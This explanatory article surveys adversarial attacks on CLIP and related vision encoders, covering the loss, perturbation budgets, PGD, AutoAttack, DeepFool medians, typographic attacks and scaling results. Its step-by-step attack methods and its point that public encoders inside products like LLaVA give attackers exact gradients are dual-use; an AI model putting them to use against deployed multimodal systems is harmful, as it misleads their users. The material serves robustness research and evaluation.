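# Adversarial fragility of CLIP and other web-scale pretrained vision encoders

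## What is CLIP, and what does it mean to attack it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for text. Training brings the embeddings of a picture and a text close together when the two match. As a result, CLIP can sort photographs into categories it wasn't trained to recognise. Many chatbots that accept images, and some robots, now use CLIP's image encoder or a related one to process visual input.

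These encoders have a weakness that researchers have known about for years but have not fixed. Someone with the network's weights can compute a change to a picture's pixels, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the encoder produce an embedding suited to a quite different picture. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image.

### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the public internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words from the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that no subject would dominate. For the image encoder, they tried a ResNet, which is an older convolutional design, and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches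 and processes them as a sequence. A final linear layer in each encoder gives the image and text embeddings the same number of dimensions.

CLIP's developers first tried having the network predict each image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, at a third of the speed of a simpler model that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Learning sped up by another factor of four when they gave the simpler model an easier task, picking out which caption belongs to which image. CLIP trains on that matching task.

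The training program takes a batch of N pairs, scales every embedding to length one, and computes the dot product of every image with every text. For vectors of length one the dot product is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the resulting contrastive loss in full. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image i and $v_i$ for that of its caption, it is

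$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the right image for caption i. The loss falls as both approach 1, so training raises the similarities of the N matching pairs and lowers those of the N² − N mismatched pairs. The model also learns t, which controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. A model that gave every pairing the same score would have a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4.

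The loss covers the images in the batch, but it has no term for how $u_i$ changes when the pixels of image $i$ change slightly.

### Classifying without training examples

To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and runs the descriptions through the text encoder. The predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding:

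$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder, and $t_k$ is the description of class k. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples.

In an example with invented numbers, a photograph of a cat has cosine similarities of 0.27 with "a photo of a cat", 0.24 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.18 with "a photo of a car", so CLIP answers "cat". If t is 100, these similarities become probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.01%. CLIP can therefore give a confident answer when the top two similarities differ by only 0.03, and an attacker has to close only that gap to change the answer.

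In practice, people write several descriptions per class and average their embeddings. Radford and colleagues matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network was trained on.

### The relatives

OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not its data, and other groups soon built their own versions. OpenCLIP is the open reproduction. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained its models on public LAION datasets of 80 million, 400 million and 2.32 billion image-text pairs. EVA-CLIP starts from an image encoder that has already been trained in another way. In *EVA-CLIP* (2023), Sun, Fang and colleagues combined two public collections to get about 2 billion pairs for training it. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) later scaled the family up to 18 billion parameters.

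SigLIP, from Zhai and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the contest within a batch by a separate yes-or-no question for every image and text: do these two match? Its training pairs come from the English part of WebLI, a private Google dataset. SigLIP 2 keeps that loss and adds others, for captioning and for predicting hidden parts of the image. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, put WebLI at 10 billion images with 12 billion texts in 109 languages, and trained on 40 billion examples, counting repeats. (Cherti and colleagues credit WebLI with 29 billion pairs. Outsiders cannot count a private dataset, so its size is best read as "billions".)

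Other encoders learn from images alone. In DINOv2, a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network that received a different crop of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 on 142 million images selected from 1.2 billion (*DINOv2*, 2023). Its successor, DINOv3, has 6.7 billion parameters, and Siméoni, Vo and colleagues drew its main training set of 1,689 million images from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures (*DINOv3*, 2025). Masked autoencoders learn to reconstruct the pixels in hidden parts of an image. He, Chen and colleagues hid 75% of each image's patches (*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, 2021). They used only ImageNet's set of about 1.28 million pictures, but *The effectiveness of MAE pre-pretraining for billion-scale pretraining* (2023) extended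 the method to billions of images.

An encoder trained only on images has no paired text encoder, so the zero-shot rule does not apply to it directly. Users normally train a small classifier on its embeddings with labelled examples.

### What counts as an attack

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, give the standard definition for zero-shot classification. Let x be an image with the correct label y. An adversarial image x′ is a valid image that satisfies

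$$\arg\max_{k}\;\cos\big(\phi(x'),\psi(t_k)\big)\neq y\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The double bars with the infinity sign denote the maximum norm, the largest change to any single colour value in the picture. The perturbation budget ε is the upper limit on this norm. An input of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, 150,528 in all, and the attacker may raise or lower each one independently by up to ε.

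Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε is commonly written as a fraction of 255. At 1/255, the smallest change such a file can record, a mid-grey value of 128 can become 127 or 129, and nobody will notice the difference in an ordinary photograph. At 4/255, or 1.6% of the full range, a grey pixel (128, 128, 128) might become (132, 124, 132). The picture still looks the same, except perhaps for a trace of grain when it is enlarged beside the original. At 8/255, or 3.1%, a careful viewer may see faint mottling on smooth areas such as a clear sky, but fur or foliage hides it.

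These descriptions are approximate, because visibility depends on the screen, the image and the shape of the perturbation. Schlarmann and colleagues call their attacks at 4/255 "imperceptible", which is their own judgement of the pictures. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) makes the weaker claim that adversarial changes are often invisible to people but still shift CLIP's embeddings. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses 8/255 as its harsher setting.

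The maximum norm is also only a rough measure of what people notice. Brightening a whole photograph by 8/255 stays within the larger budget, and so does a fine computed pattern that makes the classifier fail. Turning one black pixel white exceeds the budget by a factor of about thirty-two, though a viewer could easily miss it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted the norm as a natural choice and said that better measures of perceptual similarity were an important direction for research. It has stayed the default partly because it is easy to compute with.

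### How an attacker finds the change

Trying perturbations at random is hopeless in 150,528 dimensions, so the attacker uses the gradient. Training a network involves computing how the loss changes with each weight, and continuing the same calculation back to the input shows how the loss changes with each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ and gradient g, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Under the maximum norm, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Each term is tiny, but the sum of 150,528 of them can be large. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

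The approximation holds only close to the starting point, so one large step often lands in the wrong place. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

$$x^{(s+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(s)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L\big(x^{(s)},y\big)\Big)$$

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the image through the encoder, compare its embedding with the class descriptions, and compute the loss L for the correct class.
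3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises L.
5. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range. This is the projection Π.
6. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel value of 128 can rise to 132 in four rounds, and clipping then prevents it from going higher. In the cat example, suppose the perturbation lowers the image's similarity with "cat" from 0.27 to 0.22 and raises its similarity with "dog" from 0.24 to 0.26. The text embeddings are unchanged, but the prediction changes to "dog", with a probability of about 98%.

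Two variations are common. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and steers the model towards it. An embedding attack uses no labels and pushes the image's embedding as far as possible from its original position, so it works just as well on an encoder like DINOv2 that has no text encoder.

### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Ideally, it would be the share for which no adversarial version exists within the budget, but no attack measures that. A successful attack proves that an adversarial version exists, while a failed one may mean either that none exists or that the search was poor. Measured robust accuracy can therefore overestimate the true figure but never underestimate it. For example, if adversarial versions exist for 900 of 1,000 test images and a weak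 attack finds them for only 500, the experimenter reports a robust accuracy of 50% when the true figure is 10%.

PGD has proved less reliable as a test of robustness than Mądry and colleagues expected. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images from two small datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function.

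Auto-PGD (APGD), a replacement for PGD, adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at shrinking intervals. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks fall at steps 22, 41 and 57. APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. It also carries over part of each previous move as momentum.

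The trouble with the usual loss, cross-entropy, is that its gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the right answer approaches 100%, and a computer's finite precision may round what remains to exactly zero. PGD then has nothing to follow. A model can reach this state without being any more robust: multiply all its scores by a large constant and every answer stays the same, but the gradient disappears. (CLIP's t is a constant of just this kind.) Croce and Hein showed the effect on one published defence, where simply dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. They proposed a loss that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio:

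$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using a targeted form of the new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it still works where a defence has hidden them. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

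The better step-size rule accounts for only a modest part of this. Across the deterministic models built to resist maximum-norm attacks, the best fixed-step PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% and APGD left 54.0%, both with cross-entropy. Most of the drop in robust accuracy came from particular defences against which ordinary PGD barely worked, and an experimenter using only PGD cannot easily tell whether a new defence is one of them. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

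### What the attacker has to know

PGD needs gradients, which the attacker computes using the model's weights. This makes it a white-box attack, which *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) defines for CLIP as one where the attacker has full access to the model's parameters. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of attack that work without this access. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits many slightly different images to the running system and uses its responses to guide the attack. Square Attack is one example, and it is limited to 5,000 queries per image in AutoAttack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model whose weights are available, then uses the perturbed image against the target in the hope that it fails in the same way. Huang and colleagues consider transfer attacks more practical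 because thousands of near-identical queries cost money and look suspicious.

Anyone can download CLIP and attack it in the white-box setting, a worst case that few outsiders could arrange for most commercial classifiers. Schlarmann and colleagues note that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open systems that answer questions about images, both contain OpenAI's original image encoder with its weights unchanged. An attacker who knows or guesses that a product contains a public encoder can compute exact gradients for that part of it, even if the rest is secret.

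### Training against the attack

The best-established defence builds the attack into training. Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the loss on this image, given the current weights θ. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that it adjusts the weights to fit the perturbed images instead of the originals. If the loss stays small even at the inner maximum, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on those images, not even one that nobody has thought of yet.

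Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice training approximates it with a few steps of PGD. Schlarmann and colleagues use ten steps, each with its own forward and backward pass, so an update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as a normal one. The resulting guarantee is only as strong as the search. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they had. Like any accuracy measured this way, that is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack.

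## How small a change makes CLIP fail?

About a week after OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021, Stanislav Fort showed in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* that ordinary gradient steps could easily mislead it. He gave CLIP the ten CIFAR-10 class names as descriptions, and it classified 87.37% of the test images correctly. For each attack, he picked a wrong class and changed the pixels step by step to raise that class's probability. The probability usually passed 90% in fewer than 100 steps, and the picture still looked like the original. Fort stopped when the probability was high enough rather than at a set perturbation budget, so his post doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

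Fort then tried the altered images with descriptions he had not used in the attack. An airplane altered to match "frog" also matched "toad". Another, altered to match "deer", also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though long descriptions like this worked much less often than synonyms. He took this as evidence that, to CLIP, the altered image resembles the broad concept of a deer, and that the attack does not depend on a quirk of one label. This is plausible because the text encoder gives "frog" and "toad" similar embeddings, so an image embedding that moves close to one is also close to the other. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the exact words a classifier uses for its classes.

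### Accuracy at a fixed budget

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) extended the tests from single pictures to ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They found that imperceptible perturbations significantly reduced CLIP's accuracy on tasks it had not been trained for.

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CLIP's ViT-L/14, the encoder used in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, with AutoAttack's two versions of APGD, running each for 100 steps. Without an attack, the encoder classified 74.9% of ImageNet images correctly and averaged 73.1% accuracy over 13 other datasets. Perturbations of 2/255 reduced both figures to 0.0%. The only dataset still above 0.0% was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, at 0.1%, and it fell to 0.0% at 4/255.

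The attack worked even on datasets that CLIP normally classifies well. On STL-10, which has ten everyday classes such as ships and cats, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.0%. Accuracy also fell to 0.0% on PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a microscope image of lymph-node tissue shows cancer. CLIP normally scores 52.0% on PCAM, hardly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Merely scrambling the embeddings would have left accuracy near 50%, so a score of 0.0% means that the attacker could steer CLIP to the wrong answer image by image.

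Tests of other encoders gave similar results, though some are less direct. *LORE* (2025) ran the same two APGD attacks on the smaller ViT-B/32 and found negligible robustness. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested OpenCLIP models and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on judging which of two pictures people would find more similar to a third. Under attack at 4/255, the original encoders did worse than adversarially fine-tuned versions. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026), SigLIP scored about as low as ordinary CLIP at every budget, and far below four adversarially trained encoders. That score is not a robust accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence that SigLIP is as fragile as CLIP.

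### The smallest change that works

An accuracy of 0.0% at 2/255 does not show how much of that budget the attack needed, and a large budget can hide real differences between models. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on six CLIP encoders and four supervised classifiers trained on labelled photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At 8/255, the DeepFool attack reduced accuracy to 0% for all six CLIP encoders and to between 0.1% and 9.3% for the supervised classifiers, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes the two groups.

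DeepFool can also estimate the minimum perturbation for each image. As *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes it, the method looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes by repeatedly replacing that boundary with a linear approximation. For CLIP, let m be the gap between the image's similarity to the correct class y and its similarity to a rival class k:

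$$m(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_y)\big)-\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

Let g be the gradient of m with respect to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the same approximation as in FGSM, changing every value by ε can lower m by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, so the gap closes at

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{m(x)}{\sum_i|g_i|}$$

DeepFool does this calculation for the rival classes, moves the image towards the nearest one, and repeats both steps until the prediction changes. It may miss a smaller perturbation, so the size of the one it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum.

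Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.20 with the runner-up, a gap of 0.07. For a change of 1/255 in each pixel value to close the gap, the absolute values of the gap's gradient must add up to 0.07 × 255, or about 18. That is an average of 0.00012 for each of the 150,528 pixel values. At that average, changing one value from 0 to 1 would close about a six-hundredth of the gap.

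Random noise does far less than a computed attack of the same size. If the gradient's absolute values were all equal, noise spread evenly between −4/255 and 4/255 would typically shift the gap in this example by about 0.0004, because most of the small changes cancel out. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added noise of that strength to unattacked images from 16 datasets. CLIP's average accuracy was 61.51% without the noise and 61.61% with it. A computed attack a quarter as strong reduced it to 2.70%.

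Wang and colleagues ran DeepFool on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the median minimum perturbations, so half the images needed no more than the amount given:

| Image encoder | CLIP | Supervised counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0002 (0.05/255) | 0.0020 (0.51/255) |
| ResNet-101 | 0.0003 (0.08/255) | 0.0022 (0.56/255) |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0008 (0.20/255) | 0.0049 (1.25/255) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0009 (0.23/255) | 0.0040 (1.02/255) |
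| ResNet-50x4 | 0.0003 (0.08/255) | none |
| ResNet-50x16 | 0.0005 (0.13/255) | none |

For a typical photograph, CLIP's ViT-B/32 therefore fails after a change one fifth the size of the smallest that an ordinary image file can record. If the gap were again 0.07, a minimum change of 0.0008 would imply that the gradient's absolute values add up to about 88, roughly five times the sum in the worked example.

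Better class descriptions did not make CLIP more robust. Wang and colleagues also tested a version with automatically learned descriptions, and its medians were within 0.0001 of the original model's. They attributed the weakness to the image encoder, which was not trained on adversarial images.

### Is CLIP more fragile than a supervised classifier?

In the four pairs above, the change needed to make the supervised network fail was four to ten times as large as the change needed for CLIP. Under BIM, an attack closely related to PGD, the supervised networks also withstood larger changes, but the difference was smaller. Every CLIP encoder failed at 0.001, and the supervised networks failed at 0.002 to 0.004.

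Part of the difference may come from calculating the medians over all test images, including those the model already gets wrong. If those images count as needing no change, lower accuracy alone reduces the median. CLIP's ViT-B/32 classifies 63.4% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 78.7% for its supervised counterpart.

The two groups also had very different training data. Wang and colleagues say the supervised networks trained on ImageNet's own photographs, labelled with the same 1,000 classes used in the test. CLIP trained on roughly 300 times as many images, with captions instead of class labels, and never learned those classes as a fixed set. The supervised networks may also have been trained differently from one another. The ViT-B/16 reaches 84.2%, which is high for that design if it trained on only 1.28 million images, and many vision transformers of the time trained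 first on the larger ImageNet-21k. The comparison mixes the amount of data, the kind of label and the training objective, so it can't show which of them makes CLIP easier to attack.

On CIFAR-10 the order partly reverses. The supervised ResNets, with a simple classifier trained on their embeddings, failed at about half the change that CLIP's ResNets needed (0.0001 against 0.0002 for ResNet-50, and 0.0002 against 0.0004 for ResNet-101). The supervised vision transformers were still harder to mislead than CLIP's. The claim that CLIP is several times more fragile therefore fits the ImageNet results but does not hold in general. Every CLIP encoder failed at a median change below 1/255 on both datasets, so the absolute size of the change is the firmer finding.

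Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, compared how well CLIP and a large supervised vision transformer could tell CIFAR-10 images from those of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. He measured the chance that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of images, one from each dataset, so guessing scores 50%. CLIP's score fell from 94.68% on unaltered images to less than 10% after he changed 128 of them by up to 1/255. The supervised model's score fell from 94.28% to 27.48%. With a better scoring rule on the same embeddings, the supervised model scored 71.84% on altered images. Fort calls CLIP "by far the least robust technique" in his study, but the supervised model's two results on altered images show that the scoring rule matters as well as the encoder.

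Wang and colleagues also found CLIP weaker than the supervised model when the attacker had no access to gradients. They used two query-based attacks, NES and SPSA, which estimate the gradient from the model's output probabilities. At 8/255, these attacks left CLIP's ViT-B/32 with about 41% accuracy and the supervised ViT-B/32 with about 72%. Perturbations computed on a supervised ResNet-152 had little effect on CLIP's ViT-B/32, which kept at least 61%. The ResNet-152 differs from CLIP in both design and training, so this result is weak evidence about attacks computed on another CLIP model.

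### Can an image file hold so small a change?

The median changes needed to make CLIP fail are all too small for an ordinary image file to record. A change of 0.2/255 turns a stored value of 128 into 128.2, and saving the picture rounds it back to 128. Experimenters avoid this problem by passing fractional values straight to the network, but someone who has to send the altered picture as a file cannot do that.

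Rounding gives CLIP little protection, however, because the attacker can change fewer pixel values by a larger amount. In the linear approximation, moving a fifth of the values by a full 1/255 has about the same effect as moving all of them by 0.2/255. If the attacker picks the values with the largest gradients, even fewer are needed. For CLIP's ResNet-50, where the median perturbation is 0.05/255, changing about one value in twenty would be enough. The approximation is rough, but it suggests that a budget of 1/255 should be more than enough for most images.

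Results at 1/255 support this. Xing and colleagues used a ten-step PGD attack, which tends to change most pixel values by the full budget, here exactly one intensity level. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.69% to 1.15%. Average accuracy over all 16 datasets was 2.70%, and at 4/255 it was 0.09%. Ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack, so a stronger one would probably reduce accuracy further.

CLIP's accuracy at 1/255 varied by dataset. It was 14.67% on Caltech101 and 11.0% on STL-10, which contain plainly different objects, but only 0.02% on a set of car models and 0% on a set of aircraft models. Based on the formula for the minimum perturbation, one reason may be that the names of two aircraft models probably have similar text embeddings, so the gap between them is small to begin with. This can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10's ten classes are also plainly different and CLIP's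 accuracy on it fell from 85.12% to 0.74%.

### Words written on the picture

An attacker can also mislead CLIP by writing the name of a wrong class on the object or across the picture, which is called a typographic attack. OpenAI demonstrated this in March 2021 with an apple and a paper note that read "iPod". The attack doesn't require gradients or access to the model's weights, but a person looking at the picture will notice the writing at once.

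Two days later, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* (2021) tested whether pixel perturbations could override written words. He pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 images. With the correct name on each image, CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 test images rose from 87.37% to 100%. With a wrong name, CLIP typically gave the written class. In either case, a small pixel perturbation could still change the answer to any class he chose, and the correct name did not make the images harder to attack.

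Fort also restricted where the perturbation could go. In one example, keeping the perturbation off the sticker lowered the probability of the target class only from 98% to 96%. When he allowed changes only inside the sticker, attacks with the same budget often failed to change the answer, perhaps because the sticker covered little of the picture. He does not consider a written label an adversarial attack in the traditional sense.

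Wang and colleagues tested the effect of written words on a larger scale by printing the name of a random wrong class at eight places on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. CLIP's ViT-B/32 predicted the printed class for 13% of the images, and its ResNet-50x16 for 50%. None of the four supervised classifiers did so for more than 0.03%. These classifiers lost some accuracy (ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 68.7%), presumably because the words covered part of the picture, but nothing in their training had connected written words with classes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) has since included text overlays in an audit of models from CLIP to SigLIP 2.

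An encoder that resists pixel perturbations relatively well can still be vulnerable to written words. Of CLIP's four ResNets, the 50x16 needed the largest pixel change before it failed, but printed words misled it most often. The typographic attack exploits a useful association that CLIP learned from the web, where the words in a picture often name what it shows. Teaching an encoder to ignore such words would not remove its sensitivity to small pixel changes, just as the correct label on Fort's pictures did not.

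## Do larger encoders or more training data help?

Larger encoders trained on more images usually cope better with image changes that weren't designed to fool them, such as fog, odd colours or overlaid patterns. But under white-box attacks at the usual perturbation sizes, no web-scale encoder tested so far has kept useful accuracy unless its training included attacks. The few tests with smaller perturbations have given conflicting results on whether larger encoders or more data help at all.

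### The floor effect

Let $\delta_{\min}(x)$ be the minimum perturbation for image x, counted as zero if the model gets the unaltered image wrong. The true robust accuracy at a budget ε is then

$$R(\varepsilon)=\text{share of images with }\delta_{\min}(x)>\varepsilon$$

Once ε exceeds the minimum perturbation of every image, R is zero. Two encoders can then both score 0% even if one takes perturbations several times as large to fool, which is called a floor effect. Suppose that encoder A's minimum perturbations are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2/255, and encoder B's between 0 and 0.8/255. At 0.1/255, A keeps 50% accuracy and B keeps 87.5%, but at 2/255 both score zero.

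In most published results, attacks reduce CLIP's accuracy to about zero. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tests OpenAI's ViT-L/14, trained on 400 million pairs, and OpenCLIP's much smaller ViT-B/32, trained on about 2 billion. Without an attack, ViT-L/14 was right 81.7% of the time on the paper's picture-similarity task, and ViT-B/32 was right 85.1% of the time. After 100 steps of APGD at 4/255, both scored 0.0%, so the result doesn't show whether the larger encoder or the one trained on more data was harder to attack.

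Supervised vision transformers show how the differences disappear as the budget grows. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) ran 40 steps of PGD on three sizes of the same design. At 0.001, or about 0.26/255, the small, base and large models kept 55.4%, 48.9% and 55.1% accuracy. At the next budget they kept 24.6%, 14.6% and 23.4%, so the base model was clearly the weakest. At the largest of the four budgets the figures were 1.0%, 0.9% and 1.8%, and an experimenter who tested only there would have called the models equally fragile. (Size doesn't explain the order at the smaller budgets either, since the smallest and largest models nearly tie.)

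Only smaller budgets or minimum perturbations can therefore show a trend, and ordinary accuracy affects both.

### Size and data under white-box attack

No study appears to have varied size and data independently for CLIP encoders under white-box attack. Existing results cover OpenAI's encoders best, with a few results for OpenCLIP's. SigLIP has an indirect score from *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, which warns that SigLIP differs from the CLIP encoders in objective, scale and training recipe all at once. Comparable white-box results for DataComp and EVA-CLIP encoders seem to be missing. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023) ran PGD at several budgets on many encoders, including a CLIP ViT-B trained on 2 billion LAION pairs. But apart from the image generator Stable Diffusion, it tested nothing larger than ConvNeXt-Base, a mid-sized convolutional network, so its results show little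 about the effect of size.

OpenAI's encoders come closest to a test of size alone because they were all trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues measured a median minimum perturbation of 0.05/255 for the ResNet-50 and 0.13/255 for the ResNet-50x16. The larger network also classifies more unaltered images correctly, which by itself raises the median. Even if the whole difference came from size, the median would have to grow another thirtyfold before half the images survived an attack at 4/255.

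A better experiment could use existing models. Huang and colleagues list dozens of public encoders for their transfer attacks, and the download names show how each was trained. ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 all have versions trained on the same DataComp collection, with 13 billion images seen (counting repeats) and batches of about 90,000. Attacking those three at small budgets would test the effect of model size with the data held fixed, although the patch size changes too.

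The effect of training data is harder to isolate. The list also has a ViT-B/16 trained on a smaller DataComp collection, but that model saw only 1 billion images, in batches of about 8,000. A difference between the two ViT-B/16s could therefore come from the data, the length of training or the batch size. Two versions of ConvNeXt-Base make a better comparison. One was trained on 400 million LAION pairs and the other, which is slightly wider, on 2 billion. Both saw 13 billion images, counting repeats, though their batch sizes differ. None of these comparisons would require new training.

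### The nearest controlled experiment

Google researchers did vary both factors, but on supervised classifiers. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, took vision transformers and ResNets of several sizes, each pretrained on one of three labelled datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with PGD at 1/255. This budget is small enough to keep the models off the floor, as the robust accuracies show:

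| Model | Parameters | ImageNet (1.3 million images) | ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) | JFT-300M (300 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 86 million | 17.2% | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 million | 16.0% | 24.7% | 17.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 million | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 million | 4.8% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
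| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 7.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.9% |

Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more robust and that more pretraining data helps. The ResNets mostly fit this pattern, but the transformers fit it only partly, because both ViT-B models became steadily less robust with more data while ViT-L/16 became steadily more robust. With 1,000 test images, chance alone can move each figure by a point or two, but a fall from 14.3% to 5.4% is far too large to be due to chance.

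The effects of encoder size and training data seem to depend on each other. Among the transformers trained on ImageNet alone, the large models did no better than the base models, but after pretraining on JFT-300M, ViT-L/16 kept almost four times the robust accuracy of ViT-B/16. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also note diminishing returns beyond about 300 million parameters.

The attack was fairly weak. PGD took eight steps of an eighth of a grey level, so a pixel value reached the edge of the budget only if all eight steps went the same way. A stronger attack would lower the figures, perhaps unequally. Under the one-step FGSM attack, accuracy for the four ResNets pretrained on JFT-300M rose with every increase in size, from 30.6% to 52.7%. Under PGD, the largest fell to 17.9%, slightly below the next largest, so part of the apparent benefit of size came from using a poor attack. *On the Adversarial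 Robustness of Vision Transformers* reports that switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the small model's accuracy from 24.6% to 6.0% at the second budget, so a stronger attack could also change the order in the table above.

*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of its largest value, also found that a larger transformer is not necessarily more robust. All of these models learned from class labels, and none trained on more than 300 million images. They are a guide to what might happen with CLIP, and a rather loose one. (Models that train on attacked images are a separate case, in which size and data do seem to help.)

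### Changes not computed against the model

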